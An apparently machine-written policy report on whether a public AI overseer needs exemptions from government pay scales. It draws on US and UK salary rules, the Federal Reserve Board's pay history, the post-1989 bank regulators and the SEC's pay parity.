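# Pay Exemptions and Expert Staffing for a Public AI Overseer

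## What is an AI overseer, and how do governments normally set pay?

An AI overseer is a public body that tests, supervises or regulates the companies building the most capable AI models. The best known of these few companies, called frontier labs, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training their models takes large clusters of specialised chips and researchers with scarce skills, and the labs pay those researchers far more than governments pay almost anyone. An overseer therefore has to judge the work of people it could not hire at ordinary government rates.

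Central banks and some financial regulators have long faced a similar difficulty. Legislatures have given some of them a pay-scale exemption, which lets them set salaries outside the scale that binds other public employers. Whether an exemption would help an AI overseer depends partly on what the overseer has to do.

### The tasks and the people they need

Most existing AI bodies started with testing. Testers give a model a problem, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a piece of software, and measure how far it gets, preferably before the developer releases the model. This work needs several kinds of expertise. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses the US government's testing centre, and its *Careers at CAISSI* lists software engineers, AI research engineers and scientists, experts in cybersecurity and biological security, and measurement scientists. The engineers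 build systems that can run large batches of trials quickly. The security experts know what a real attack involves. The measurement scientists check whether a benchmark, meaning a standard set of questions or tasks, measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and whether its scores predict anything outside the test.

Frontier labs also write safety reports on their new models, and an overseer has to read them critically. The reader must know how training goes wrong and how a developer can get a reassuring but misleading result by accident, for instance because the model found a shortcut through the test. The best readers are probably people who have recently trained or tested such models, and they are the hardest for a government to recruit.

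Inspection means going into a lab to see how well it guards its models against theft and whether employees follow the company's own safety procedures. Security engineers can do much of this, alongside trained auditors who know how to sample records, question staff and notice a missing document. A government might instead license private evaluators, known as independent verification organisations, to do the testing. The overseer would then need people who can judge an evaluator's methods and spot its conflicts of interest. Finally, an overseer with legal powers may order a company to correct a fault. This takes lawyers to build a case that will survive in court, economists to weigh the costs, and engineers to judge whether the proposed remedy would work.

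So an overseer competes directly with the frontier labs for only some of its staff. Lawyers and auditors have well-paid alternatives too, but governments have long hired them and know roughly what it takes to recruit them.

### Three existing bodies

The American body has had three names since 2023. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, NIST (2025) reported that the government planned to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Around the same time, an executive order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

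According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified tests for capabilities that could threaten national security, prioritizing cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it is partly an advocate for the industry whose products it tests.

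Its position in late 2026 was unsettled. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports, citing two former officials, that the government had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

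Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading AI systems before and after release. It also studies how far AI can assist cyber attacks, how well developers' safeguards prevent misuse, and how people could keep control of a system whose aims differ from theirs. AISI has no regulatory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model or order a company to change one. The labs that give it early access do so voluntarily.

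The EU AI Office, by contrast, operates as part of the European Commission, which created it by a decision of 24 January 2024 (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026). Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the Office has sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). These are models that can perform many different tasks, and they include every leading model from a frontier lab.

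The European AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), these include requesting documents, obtaining access to models to evaluate them, requiring companies to reduce a risk, and fining them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of the most advanced models must also address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control over the system, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. The Office's staff includes technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it.

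These differences in power affect what each body needs its experts for. AISI and CAISSI need them to be useful enough to labs that the labs keep cooperating. The AI Office can compel a company to hand over documents, but it needs experts to understand them, and it may lose a case in court over a technical mistake.

### The American pay scale

Most professional employees of the US federal government are on the General Schedule, a pay table of 15 grades (GS-1 to GS-15) with ten steps in each. Officials assign each job a grade based on its difficulty and responsibility, and employees normally move up a step after one to three years of acceptable work. Base pay in 2026 runs from $22,584 a year at the bottom of GS-1 to $164,301 at the top of GS-15, according to *Salary Table 2026-GS* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. The president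 usually sets the yearly raise by executive order, and OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* lists the 2026 raise as 1.0%.

A locality payment raises base pay to reflect wages in the area. It adds 33.94% around Washington (OPM, *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, 2026) and 46.34% around San Francisco (FEDweek, *Salary Table 2026-SF*, 2026). CAISSI has an office in each city.

The law then imposes a ceiling. Base pay and locality payment together may not exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate five-level scale for top officials. In OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) level I, the rate for cabinet secretaries, is $253,100, level IV is $197,200 and level V is $184,900. Applying the locality rates and the ceiling to the base ranges in NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) gives these salaries for the three highest grades:

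| Grade | Base pay | Washington area | San Francisco area |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-13 | $90,925–$118,204 | $121,785–$158,322 | $133,060–$172,980 |
| GS-14 | $107,446–$139,684 | $143,913–$187,093 | $157,236–$197,200 |
| GS-15 | $126,384–$164,301 | $169,279–$197,200 | $184,950–$197,200 |

The pay ceiling matters most where the AI labs are located. In San Francisco, a GS-15 employee reaches it at the third of ten steps, so the remaining seven steps bring no raise. The top two steps of GS-14 are also capped, so an engineer at either step can earn the same as a supervisor one grade higher.

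An agency can have its own pay table and still be subject to this ceiling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) sets the last three steps of grade 15 at $197,200. The Department of Commerce, which includes CAISSI, groups the 15 grades into five broad bands. These give managers more choice in setting starting salaries, but the highest band in the department's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) also ends at $197,200. When an agency claims to have flexible pay, it is worth checking whether it can pay above the ceiling.

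### British pay bands and approvals

In Britain, each department sets its own pay for civil servants below the senior ranks, within a central limit on how fast its total pay bill may grow. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Pay Remit Guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) sets that limit at 3.5% for 2026–27. Because the limit applies to the total, a department may give scarce specialists a larger rise if it gives other staff a smaller one. To exceed the limit to solve a staffing problem, a department must make a business case. It must use data to show that its trouble recruiting or keeping staff is exceptional, how far low pay is the cause, and that savings will cover the expense in the medium term.

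The Cabinet Office sets pay for the Senior Civil Service centrally. UK Government's *Practitioner Guidance on the 2026-27 Senior Civil Service Pay Framework* (2026) lists the 2026–27 bands as £86,000 to £117,800 for deputy directors, £105,000 to £162,500 for directors and £135,000 to £208,100 for directors general. Departments can add a "pivotal role allowance" for a specialist at serious risk of leaving. These allowances should normally total no more than 0.5% of the organisation's senior pay bill. Departments may not use them to attract new recruits, so the allowance does little to help a young organisation hire AI researchers.

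Across central government, total pay above £174,000 also generally needs approval from the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a minister who has delegated much of this authority for senior civil servants to the civil service's chief operating officer. The threshold was £150,000 until 2025, according to *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval* (Markson, 2025). HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) describes the process as scrutiny, not a cap, and the scrutiny increases the further a salary rises above the threshold. Departments should allow at least three weeks for a decision. A British body that wants to pay an engineer £200,000 therefore generally needs approval, whereas an American agency needs a separate legal power to exceed the General Schedule's ceiling.

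### Why governments use uniform scales

The oldest argument for a common pay scale is that people who do equally demanding work should earn about the same, whichever office employs them. A published scale makes it easier to see when they do not. HM Treasury asks for senior pay to be consistent across grades for fairness, and the Cabinet Office expects departments to assess how a pay proposal would affect equality.

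Governments also set common pay limits to control costs. They employ so many people that when one group gets a generous deal, others soon use it to argue for their own. Departments also hire from one another, and without common limits they can bid up specialists' pay without adding any expertise to the government as a whole. An exemption for an AI overseer could have this effect if the overseer recruited mainly from other public bodies.

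Pay scales also protect against favouritism. Equal pay for work of equal value and protection from personal favouritism are among the basic principles of the federal civil service in US law. If a published table fixes most of a salary, a minister has little room to reward a loyal official or punish an awkward one. This protection is especially valuable in a regulator, where an inspector may have to report findings that neither the company nor the government wants to hear. An exemption that let political superiors adjust individual salaries at will would weaken this protection, so who sets the higher pay, and by what rules, matters as well as the amount.

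A government pay scale grades a job by comparing it with other government jobs, with little regard for what the person could earn elsewhere. For many occupations the resulting pay gap is tolerable, since public employment offers security, pensions and interesting work. It becomes a serious problem when a few companies can spend very large sums competing for a small group of people.

### The comparison with central banks

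Central banks offer a possible solution. They deal every day with commercial banks whose traders and executives earn far more than civil servants, and many of them also supervise those banks. Yet they maintain large staffs of economists, lawyers and bank examiners. The US Federal Reserve, for example, sets its salaries outside the General Schedule. Even if a central bank pays less than an investment bank, it pays enough that capable people who like the work can afford to stay for a long time, so it has its own experts when it deals with well-paid firms.

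That is a reasonable model for an AI overseer, but pay may explain less of the result than it appears to. Central banks also have prestige and often their own income. Universities teach the economics and finance that their staff need, and much of the research is public, but much of what matters about training a frontier model is known only inside the companies that do it.

Could an AI overseer keep enough expertise if it were exempt from government pay rules and had engineers seconded from the labs? The answer depends partly on how much of the pay gap an exemption could close and whether legislators would tolerate the salaries. But even a well-paid expert who left a lab two years ago may no longer have frontier-current expertise, meaning hands-on knowledge of how the newest models are built and trained. Secondees would bring that knowledge, but they would also expect to return to a company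 that the overseer supervises, which raises doubts about their independence. How much these problems matter depends on how much expertise the work requires. An overseer may have to match the labs' own researchers, or it may need only evaluative competence, the ability to test a model or check a developer's evidence about it without being able to build one.

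## How does the Federal Reserve pay outside the federal scale?

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. *Is the Federal Reserve Overstaffed or Overworked* (Levin, 2025) describes the Board as an independent federal agency and the Reserve Banks as private institutions with government charters. They set pay under different rules. An American AI overseer would probably be a federal agency like the Board, so the Board's exemption is the closer model. That exemption comes from two passages of law written twenty years apart.

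### The law

The older passage is section 11(l) of the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. *Applicability of Senior Executive Service* (1979), an opinion by GAO, the audit office of Congress, reproduces it in full. Section 11(l) let the Board hire the attorneys, experts and clerks it needed, set their salaries itself, and appoint them without regard to the Civil Service Act of 1883. But the president could still place the Board's staff in the "classified service", the federal posts that followed the common civil service rules, so a single presidential order might have ended the arrangement.

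Congress strengthened the Federal Reserve Board's pay exemption in the Banking Act of 1933, which amended section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act. Under the current wording, published in the Board's *Section 10. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, the employment, pay, leave and expenses of Board staff are "governed solely" by the Act, by specific amendments to it, and by Board rules consistent with it. Because amendments must be "specific", Congress has to amend this Act to change how the Board pays people, and a law about federal employees in general is not enough.

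Under Section 10, the Board also levies an assessment on the Reserve Banks twice a year, in proportion to their capital and surplus, to cover its expected expenses and salaries. Under the law, these funds are neither government funds nor appropriated money. Unlike most federal agencies, the Board therefore does not depend on Congress for its budget. This matters because permission to pay high salaries is of little use to an agency that can't afford them. In 2025 the Board levied $1.577 billion for its operating and capital spending, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System Financial Statements* (2026).

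The Board's spending on salaries eventually reduces the government's income by the same amount, because the Reserve Banks pass their surplus profits to the Treasury. The Fed's supporters often point out that taxpayers do not fund these salaries, but this is true only in the narrow sense that the Reserve Banks earn their income from the securities they hold.

### Two disputes over the exemption

The Ramspeck Act of November 1940 allowed President Roosevelt to bring many more federal employees into the classified service. On 27 December, before knowing whether the Board's staff would be included, its chairman, Marriner Eccles, sent Roosevelt a memorandum arguing for leaving the Board out and a letter to the Civil Service Commission for him to sign. Roosevelt signed the letter within three days. The commission replied on 3 January that it would follow his wishes, and Eccles (1941) told the government's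 budget director on 7 January.

In the memorandum, Eccles argued that Congress had never appropriated money for the Board's expenses, and that the Board's 450 or so employees belonged with the more than 11,000 people at the Reserve Banks, whom the president could not bring into the classified service without new legislation. He added that moving the Board's staff might force the government to pay for their pensions, and that a Senate committee was about to study the whole system of bank supervision. He did not claim that the Board needed higher pay to attract experts. In 1940 the exemption was a matter of institutional independence, and it became a recruiting tool much later.

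The other dispute followed the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which created the Senior Executive Service, a government-wide corps of senior managers with its own pay rules. OPM held that the Board's senior staff belonged in it. Citing the gap in section 11(l), OPM argued that the staff's independence had always been conditional because the president could have moved them into the classified service at any time. An executive order in April 1941 had placed nearly all remaining federal posts in that service unless the government listed them as exceptions, and another order that December listed the Board's posts. OPM concluded that the Board's employees were already in the civil service as an excepted group, so the 1978 law covered them.

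GAO rejected this in July 1979, in opinion B-195418. It relied mainly on the standard rule that a law on a narrow subject survives a later law on a broad one unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. The Federal Reserve Act dealt with this question specifically, while the 1978 Act dealt with senior managers in general, and nothing in the 1978 Act's legislative history suggested that Congress had considered the Board. The two laws could also operate together, so there was no need to read one as repealing the other.

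GAO also took the letters that Eccles had arranged in 1940 as evidence that Roosevelt had meant to keep the Board entirely outside the civil service, which made it hard to read his later orders as putting it inside. It also cited a Board memorandum of March 1941, according to which one of Roosevelt's assistants had told Eccles that the Board was not covered and "just to forget it".

GAO ruled only on the Senior Executive Service, but its reasoning applies more widely. Anyone drafting an exemption for an AI overseer would have good reason to copy the 1933 wording, because governments reform their civil services every few decades and usually overlook some small agencies.

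### From permission to market pay

The Board barely used its freedom to pay outside the federal scale until 1989. Levin writes that its pay scales mirrored those of other federal employees from 1913 to 1988. The Federal Reserve Board's *Supporting Statement for the Compensation and Salary Surveys* (2023) gives the reasons for the change. Key employees were leaving, especially economists, attorneys and financial analysts. The Board was also struggling to hire experienced professionals and top graduates, and morale was low because staff believed they could earn more elsewhere.

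The Board then built what it calls a market-sensitive salary structure. It worked with a consulting firm to group its posts into job families and choose benchmark jobs within them that it could match to similar jobs at other employers. It now takes part in a salary survey every two years, alongside several other financial regulators, and buys the results. The survey covers salary ranges, actual salaries, bonuses, benefits and working hours. The Board uses the data to propose new ranges for its grades and to set merit increases. Between surveys, it can phone or email about ten employers for a quick answer on a particular job.

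This method gives the Board its own pay scale in place of the federal one, and it limits managers' discretion to some extent because they must set pay within ranges based on outside evidence. *The Board's Payroll Controls Are Generally Effective* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2021), an inspector general's audit of 15 months of payroll, found one employee whose salary had exceeded the maximum for the grade for five months. The payroll office then added a check to catch such cases.

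It is harder to tell whether the 1989 change helped the Board keep experts, because the Board's statement explains why it raised pay but gives no turnover figures from before and after.

### What the staff earn

The Board's grades carry the prefix FR, and recent job advertisements show what they pay. A February 2026 advertisement on the job board Wall Street Careers (2026) lists $128,600 to $241,300 for grades FR-26 and FR-27. Another on the same site, posted a day earlier, lists $140,500 to $276,400 for FR-27 and FR-28. Together, they show that FR-27 pays $140,500 to $241,300 and FR-28 pays up to $276,400. The General Schedule ceiling that year was $197,200. The Federal Reserve Board's *Director, Reserve Bank Operations and Payment Systems* (2026) advertises a post at the top of the organisation, heading one of its divisions.

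| Post at the Board, Washington, 2026 | Salary range | Maximum compared with the General Schedule ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| FR-27 | $140,500–$241,300 | 22% higher |
| FR-28 | up to $276,400 | 40% higher |
| Division director | $303,600–$345,900 | 75% higher |

The comparison is a little unfair for the director, whose counterparts in other agencies would be in the Senior Executive Service. Pay there can reach level II of the Executive Schedule ($228,000 for 2026, according to OPM). The Board's lowest salary for a division director is still a third higher than that.

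Recruits do not usually start near the top of these ranges. In September 2026 the Board advertised a post in insurance supervision, again at FR-26 to FR-27. The notice on Wall Street Careers (2026) gives an expected salary of $128,600 to $190,900, which is entirely below the General Schedule ceiling. An ordinary agency could in principle match that offer but not the prospect of later raises, because its employee's pay would stop at the ceiling, while the Board's employee could eventually earn about $44,000 above it in the same grade.

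The gap used to be smaller. In the Federal Reserve Board's *2012 FR Salary Structures* (2012), grade FR-27 had a maximum of $153,310, just under that year's General Schedule ceiling of $155,500. By 2026 the FR-27 maximum had risen 57% and the ceiling only 27%. This comparison is rough, because the content of the grades may have changed. The ceiling also rose more slowly than consumer prices, which suggests that the gap widened partly because pay in the rest of the government fell behind.

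Average pay at the Board is less striking. The inspector general's audit covered January 2019 to March 2020, when the Board paid $498.5 million to 3,112 employees. That is about $160,200 each over 15 months, or $128,000 a year. The true average for a full-time employee was probably somewhat higher, because the 3,112 must include people who joined or left partway through. But the payments also include premium pay, which would push the estimate above base salary. The Board's recent accounts can't be used to update the estimate because they combine salaries with fees for contract staff in a single figure, $711.6 million for 2025.

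Fortune's *At least 113 staffers at U.S. Fed earn more than Janet Yellen* (2014) reported an average Board salary of $121,279 that year, which was less than at several other financial regulators. So the exemption has mainly let the Board pay its senior specialists and managers more than the General Schedule allows, and has not made pay lavish for all staff.

Levin takes a harsher view. By his calculation, average pay at the Board rose 67% after inflation between 2007 and 2024, while at other large federal agencies it hardly moved. Some of the increase may reflect a different mix of staff, since average pay also rises when an employer replaces clerks with economists. The increase is also hard to reconcile with the two averages above, which are more than five years apart but differ by only about 6% before inflation. Either most of the increase came before 2014 or the figures measure different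 things. Levin's complaint about oversight is stronger. The law restricts GAO's reviews of the Fed, and the Fed's inspector general is an employee whom the chair appoints, so no outsider has ever examined whether the salaries are worth the money.

The Board has been reluctant to disclose what it pays. In 2014 it responded to a request for the salaries of all staff above $130,810 by releasing, with some exceptions, only those of at least $225,000. House Republicans were then sponsoring a bill to force fuller disclosure. Even former Senator Ted Kaufman, who thought the Fed needed to pay for talent, told Reuters that public bodies have no natural pressure to keep costs down. An overseer that funds itself and sets its own pay would face the same criticism, and could answer it better if it published its salaries from the start.

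### Why staff can earn more than the chair

The exemption covers the Board's employees but not the seven governors who run it. The law ties the chair's salary to level I of the Executive Schedule and the other governors' salaries to level II. The official 2026 rates for those levels are $253,100 and $228,000, but the Federal Reserve Board gives the chair's salary as $203,500 and the other governors' as $183,100. The difference is probably due to the pay freeze described in OPM's *Updated Guidance Pay Freeze for Certain Senior Political Officials*, which limits what political appointees on the Executive Schedule can receive.

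As a result, some Federal Reserve employees can earn more than the chair. The division director in the 2026 advertisement would earn at least $100,000 more, and a specialist at FR-27, two grades below the top of the 2012 table, can also earn more than the chair. This was already true in 2014, when the 113 highest-paid employees averaged $246,506 and the chair, Janet Yellen, earned $201,700. The inspector general earned the most, at $312,000.

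Staff at the Federal Reserve Board can earn more than the governors they work for, which looks odd but is central to how the exemption works. Elsewhere in the federal government, the pay of top political officials caps the pay of everyone beneath them, and Congress is reluctant to raise it because voters dislike seeing politicians and their appointees get a raise. At the Board, the cap applies only to the seven governors. They take the job for a few years, for its influence and standing, and many can earn large sums afterwards. The staff stay longer and gain less from the prestige of the job. A law that gave an AI overseer flexible pay but capped it at the director's salary would miss much of the benefit.

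### The Reserve Banks, the Bank of England and the ECB

The Reserve Banks have even more freedom to set pay. Their employees were never in the federal civil service, so they did not need an exemption from it. Each bank has its own board of directors, but the Board of Governors in Washington controls pay for the most senior jobs. Under the policy the Board described in 2010, a new Reserve Bank president normally started at 85% of the midpoint of the salary range, or 95% in New York, and a bank that wanted to offer more had to ask the Board. In 2008, according to the Board, pay for officers in the highest-paying group of banks was capped at $411,200, slightly more than the US president's salary. Levin reports that the average Reserve Bank president now earns more than the US president and nearly twice as much as the Treasury secretary.

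Most Reserve Bank staff earn far less than this. In 2010 the banks paid 17,015 staff a total of $1.49 billion in salaries, an average of about $88,000. The Reserve Banks also do much of the Fed's day-to-day bank supervision, so some of the examiners who deal with large commercial banks work for bodies that are separate from the civil service. A government could consider the same arrangement for an AI overseer.

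Bank of England staff are not civil servants, and the pay remit that binds government departments does not cover them. The Bank's board, the Court of Directors, is responsible for pay, and a committee of its non-executive members handles the governors' salaries. Unlike in the United States, no statute ties the governor's pay to a minister's.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has its own employment conditions, separate from the European Commission's staff rules. Its Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's six-member Executive Board and the heads of the euro area's national central banks, sets these conditions on a proposal from the Executive Board. The Governing Council also sets the salaries of Executive Board members, who may not vote on them. A committee proposes these salaries, and the Governing Council and the EU's member governments each appoint half of its members.

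The ECB and the Bank of England have as much freedom over pay as the Fed but face more outside scrutiny. Levin notes that the EU's auditors regularly examine the ECB and that the Bank of England has an independent evaluation office. These examples suggest that a central bank can accept outside audits without losing control of its salaries.

### Whom a central bank has to outbid

The Fed keeps its experts even though it has never come close to paying them what Wall Street would. Fortune reported that managing directors at large investment banks usually earned a salary of around $250,000 in 2014, plus bonuses of two or three times that in good years. The Board's 113 best-paid employees had almost the same base salary, but they earned perhaps a quarter to a third as much as the bankers once the bankers' bonuses are included.

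The Board can accept this because it mostly competes for staff with employers that pay less than investment banks. Its own list of competitors includes academic institutions and monetary authorities as well as financial organisations. A researcher with a doctorate in economics who turns down the Fed is quite likely to end up at a university, another central bank or a body such as the International Monetary Fund.

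The Board's June 2005 salary survey, preserved in OMB.report's *FR 29a Annual Salary Survey*, shows that its pay differed little from that group's. The survey matched four levels of economist at the Board with similar jobs at 15 to 22 other organisations, including Reserve Banks, regulators and private employers. The averages below include the Board and give each organisation equal weight, regardless of size.

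| Level of economist, 2005 | Board, base salary | All organisations, base salary | Board, with bonuses and other cash | All organisations, with bonuses and other cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist I | $103,500 | $92,300 | $103,600 | $93,000 |
| Economist II | $112,900 | $111,500 | $124,200 | $113,600 |
| Senior economist | $130,800 | $133,700 | $150,700 | $136,200 |
| Section chief | $148,500 | $170,300 | $170,700 | $176,400 |

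The Board paid junior economists more than the average employer in the survey did, and it also paid senior economists more once bonuses are counted. It paid less than average for section chiefs, who manage other economists, so its pay seems to have been least competitive for staff with the most management experience. One private employer paid its only section chief $228,900, about 50 percent more than the Board's average base salary for that role.

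The figures are old, and the choice of employers biases them. The Board chose the organisations, and many were other public bodies that used similar surveys to set their own pay, so to some degree these employers were copying one another. Including more hedge funds would have made the Board's pay look worse. Still, the Board's choice suggests that most of the economists who left were not going to hedge funds, because a survey built around Reserve Banks and regulators would have been of little use for stopping them.

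Recent evidence on economists' pay is thin. America by Numbers' *H1B Visa Salaries at Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* lists only one visa filing in 2026, for an economist at $170,000. That salary is well within what the General Schedule allows in Washington, so the Board may hardly need the exemption to hire some of its researchers.

Economists join the Federal Reserve partly for the work. The Federal Reserve Board has more than 500 researchers, including over 400 economists with doctorates, and describes them as leading contributors to major journals. In a recruitment brochure for young economists from around 2012, the Board emphasized its research library, computing support, seminars with outside speakers and colleagues with similar interests. Staff can also work with confidential data on banks that no university could obtain, and their analysis may influence an interest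 rate decision. Because they publish, they maintain a reputation that lets them return to a university later, which makes a moderate salary easier to accept.

For three-quarters of a century before 1989, the Board maintained an expert staff on salaries much like those of other agencies, so prestige and interesting work must have counted for a lot. By the late 1980s, however, the Board concluded that these were no longer enough and that it had to pay more. The most plausible reading is that non-financial attractions can make up for a moderate pay gap but not for one that keeps growing.

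An AI overseer would face stronger competition for staff than a central bank does. Machine-learning researchers can also go to universities, but the frontier labs recruit from the same pool, offer many of the same intellectual attractions and pay far more. The labs also have the largest computing clusters and the newest models, so the overseer could not count on having better research facilities, as a central bank often can. It could still attract researchers by letting them publish, but CAISSI has stopped publishing, so a young researcher who joined it would have little to show a future employer.

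## Did pay freedom help other agencies hire and keep experts?

The Federal Reserve Board explained why it wanted to raise salaries in 1989 but gave no figures on what the increase achieved. The evidence from other American agencies is better. Congress freed most bank regulators from the General Schedule in 1989 and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets, in 2002. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which need engineers and scientists, received special pay powers later.

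Higher pay might help an agency recruit experts, keep them longer or supervise companies better. Most of the evidence is about keeping them, and very little is about the quality of supervision.

### The bank regulators and the 1989 law

Many American savings associations, which took deposits and made home loans, failed in the 1980s. Starting in 1972, their regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, set up three subsidiaries, two of them to avoid federal pay limits. It paid the subsidiaries' top executives six-figure salaries when the highest civil service salary was $75,500. GAO concluded that the subsidiaries' staff were federal employees and that the Bank Board had illegally exempted more than 500 of them from the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exemptions to Federal Pay Limit Called Illegal*.

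In response to the savings crisis, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA), which let several regulators set their own pay. Six agencies, including the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, must tell one another and Congress what they pay. They must also try to keep their pay comparable. GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007) explains that Congress wanted to stop the agencies from competing for the same employees.

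The law does not define "comparable", so each agency chose its own test. In 2006 the FDIC aimed to set its pay ranges within 10% of the group's average, while some other agencies had no fixed target. The results varied widely. In San Francisco, the OCC added 28% to base pay and the Office of Thrift Supervision added 46.7%.

The agencies compare pay through salary surveys like the Federal Reserve Board's, in which employers match their own jobs to a set of job descriptions. For years the regulators ran separate surveys and had to answer one another's overlapping questionnaires. By 2010 eight of them, including the Federal Reserve Board and the SEC, were running a joint survey. The figures in the Federal Reserve's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2010) imply that about 35 employers answered it each year and that each spent about six hours on it.

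Few employees moved between regulators under this system. From 1990 to 2006, 15,627 people resigned or transferred from nine regulators, and 86% of them left the federal government. The number who moved to another of the nine each year ranged from 16 in 1997 to 97 in 1991, out of 15,000 to 20,000 staff. GAO thought the low numbers might mean the comparability rules were working. But its figures began in 1990, so they cannot show whether such moves were more common before the law. Officials also told GAO that they competed for staff mainly with private employers.

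Congress has since added newer agencies to the list. The current text, on the legal website OpenJurist, includes the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Congress could add an AI overseer in the same way, but the rule would tie the overseer's pay to that of other regulators. If pay at all these agencies fell behind industry pay, each could still truthfully report that its salaries were comparable to the others'.

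### Why the SEC wanted pay parity

The SEC remained on the General Schedule until 2002 and lost staff quickly during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. More than 1,000 people, about a third of the workforce, left between 1998 and 2000, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001). Turnover among attorneys, accountants and examiners averaged 15% in 2000, more than twice the rate in similar federal jobs. In 2001 the agency had 280 vacancies.

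GAO surveyed 1,380 current and 336 former members of these professions. About 70% of current staff and 78% of former staff called pay an important reason to leave. Promotion prospects came next, at 43% and 57%, though many staff probably wanted promotion partly for the money. SEC officials told GAO that their staff often earned half as much as people in similar private-sector jobs, and 18% to 39% less than staff at other financial regulators.

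In its plan for the new pay system, *Pay Parity Implementation*, the SEC acknowledged that it could never match law and accounting firms, which had offered departing senior attorneys $185,000 to $250,000. Its complaint was that other regulators paid more. A second-year attorney could earn at most $72,000 at the SEC but up to $97,800 in a similar job at the FDIC. Yet GAO's figures on moves between regulators suggest that few SEC employees left for the FDIC and its peers. Parity probably mattered more because it raised pay and reduced resentment than because it stopped other regulators from hiring SEC staff.

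The SEC had already tried smaller remedies. In 1992 OPM let it pay experienced attorneys and accountants about 10% above base salary, which helped for a short time. Two years later the government introduced locality pay. Staff on the special rates could not receive it, so their advantage shrank with each annual increase. The SEC also gave selected employees retention allowances of 5% to 20% of base pay, but ten recipients left in 2000 alone.

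The SEC gained pay parity in January 2002, when the president signed a law that also cut the fees the agency collects on securities transactions. OPM had opposed the change because it feared separate pay systems would fragment the civil service and make it harder for employees to move between agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*.

Unlike the Federal Reserve Board, the SEC also needed Congress to provide the money each year. The SEC estimated the cost at $76 million for fiscal 2003, but the administration left that money out of its proposed budget. The administration did let the agency ask Congress for about $25 million in unspent fees so that it could start in 2002.

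The new scale took effect in May 2002. Under the SEC's plan, staff in Washington would receive at least 8% more and staff in New York at least 11% more, with larger raises for many experienced attorneys, accountants and examiners. Supervisors would earn about 6% more than other staff at the equivalent grade. Before this, new managers often took on more responsibility without a raise.

### How much of the improvement came from pay?

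Turnover at the SEC fell by half between 2000 and 2005. The table combines figures from GAO's reports and from *Securities and Exchange Commission* (Hillman 2003), a GAO director's testimony to Congress. The figures for 2000 to 2002 cover attorneys, accountants and examiners, and the later ones may cover a wider group.

| Fiscal year | Average turnover at the SEC | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 15% | None |
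| 2001 | 9% | New special rates from March 2001 |
| 2002 | 6% | New pay scale from May 2002 |
| 2003, by July | about 4% | None |
| 2005 | 7.5% | None |

The largest fall came too early for parity to have caused it directly. Fiscal 2001 ended in September 2001, more than three months before the president signed the law and more than seven months before anyone received the new salaries.

The economic downturn is the obvious alternative explanation. The stock market boom ended in 2000, a recession followed in 2001, and law firms and brokers had less reason to recruit from the SEC. Turnover across the federal government fell only slightly, from 6.8% to 6.4%, but this is weak evidence against this explanation because few other agencies employ so many people whom the securities industry wants to hire.

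The special rates that OPM approved in March 2001 for experienced attorneys, accountants and examiners may also have helped. A rough comparison, combining the SEC's turnover rates with GAO's figures for the size of each profession, suggests that turnover in these three professions fell from about 16% to 9% in 2001, while turnover among other staff fell from about 10% to 8%. The larger fall in the three professions would fit an effect of the extra pay, but a slump in hiring by law and accounting firms would have produced the same pattern. Some employees may also have stayed because they expected parity, since both houses of Congress had approved versions of it by June 2001.

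Turnover rose again between 2003 and 2005 as the job market recovered, even though the pay system was still in place. The economy therefore probably explains a good part of the earlier fall. But turnover in 2005 was still only half the 2000 rate, so some of the improvement lasted.

A later note on the recommendations in GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002) attributes the lower turnover to pay parity, a larger budget, faster hiring and several retention programmes. Hillman had said in 2003 that parity might explain part of the decline and the economy another part.

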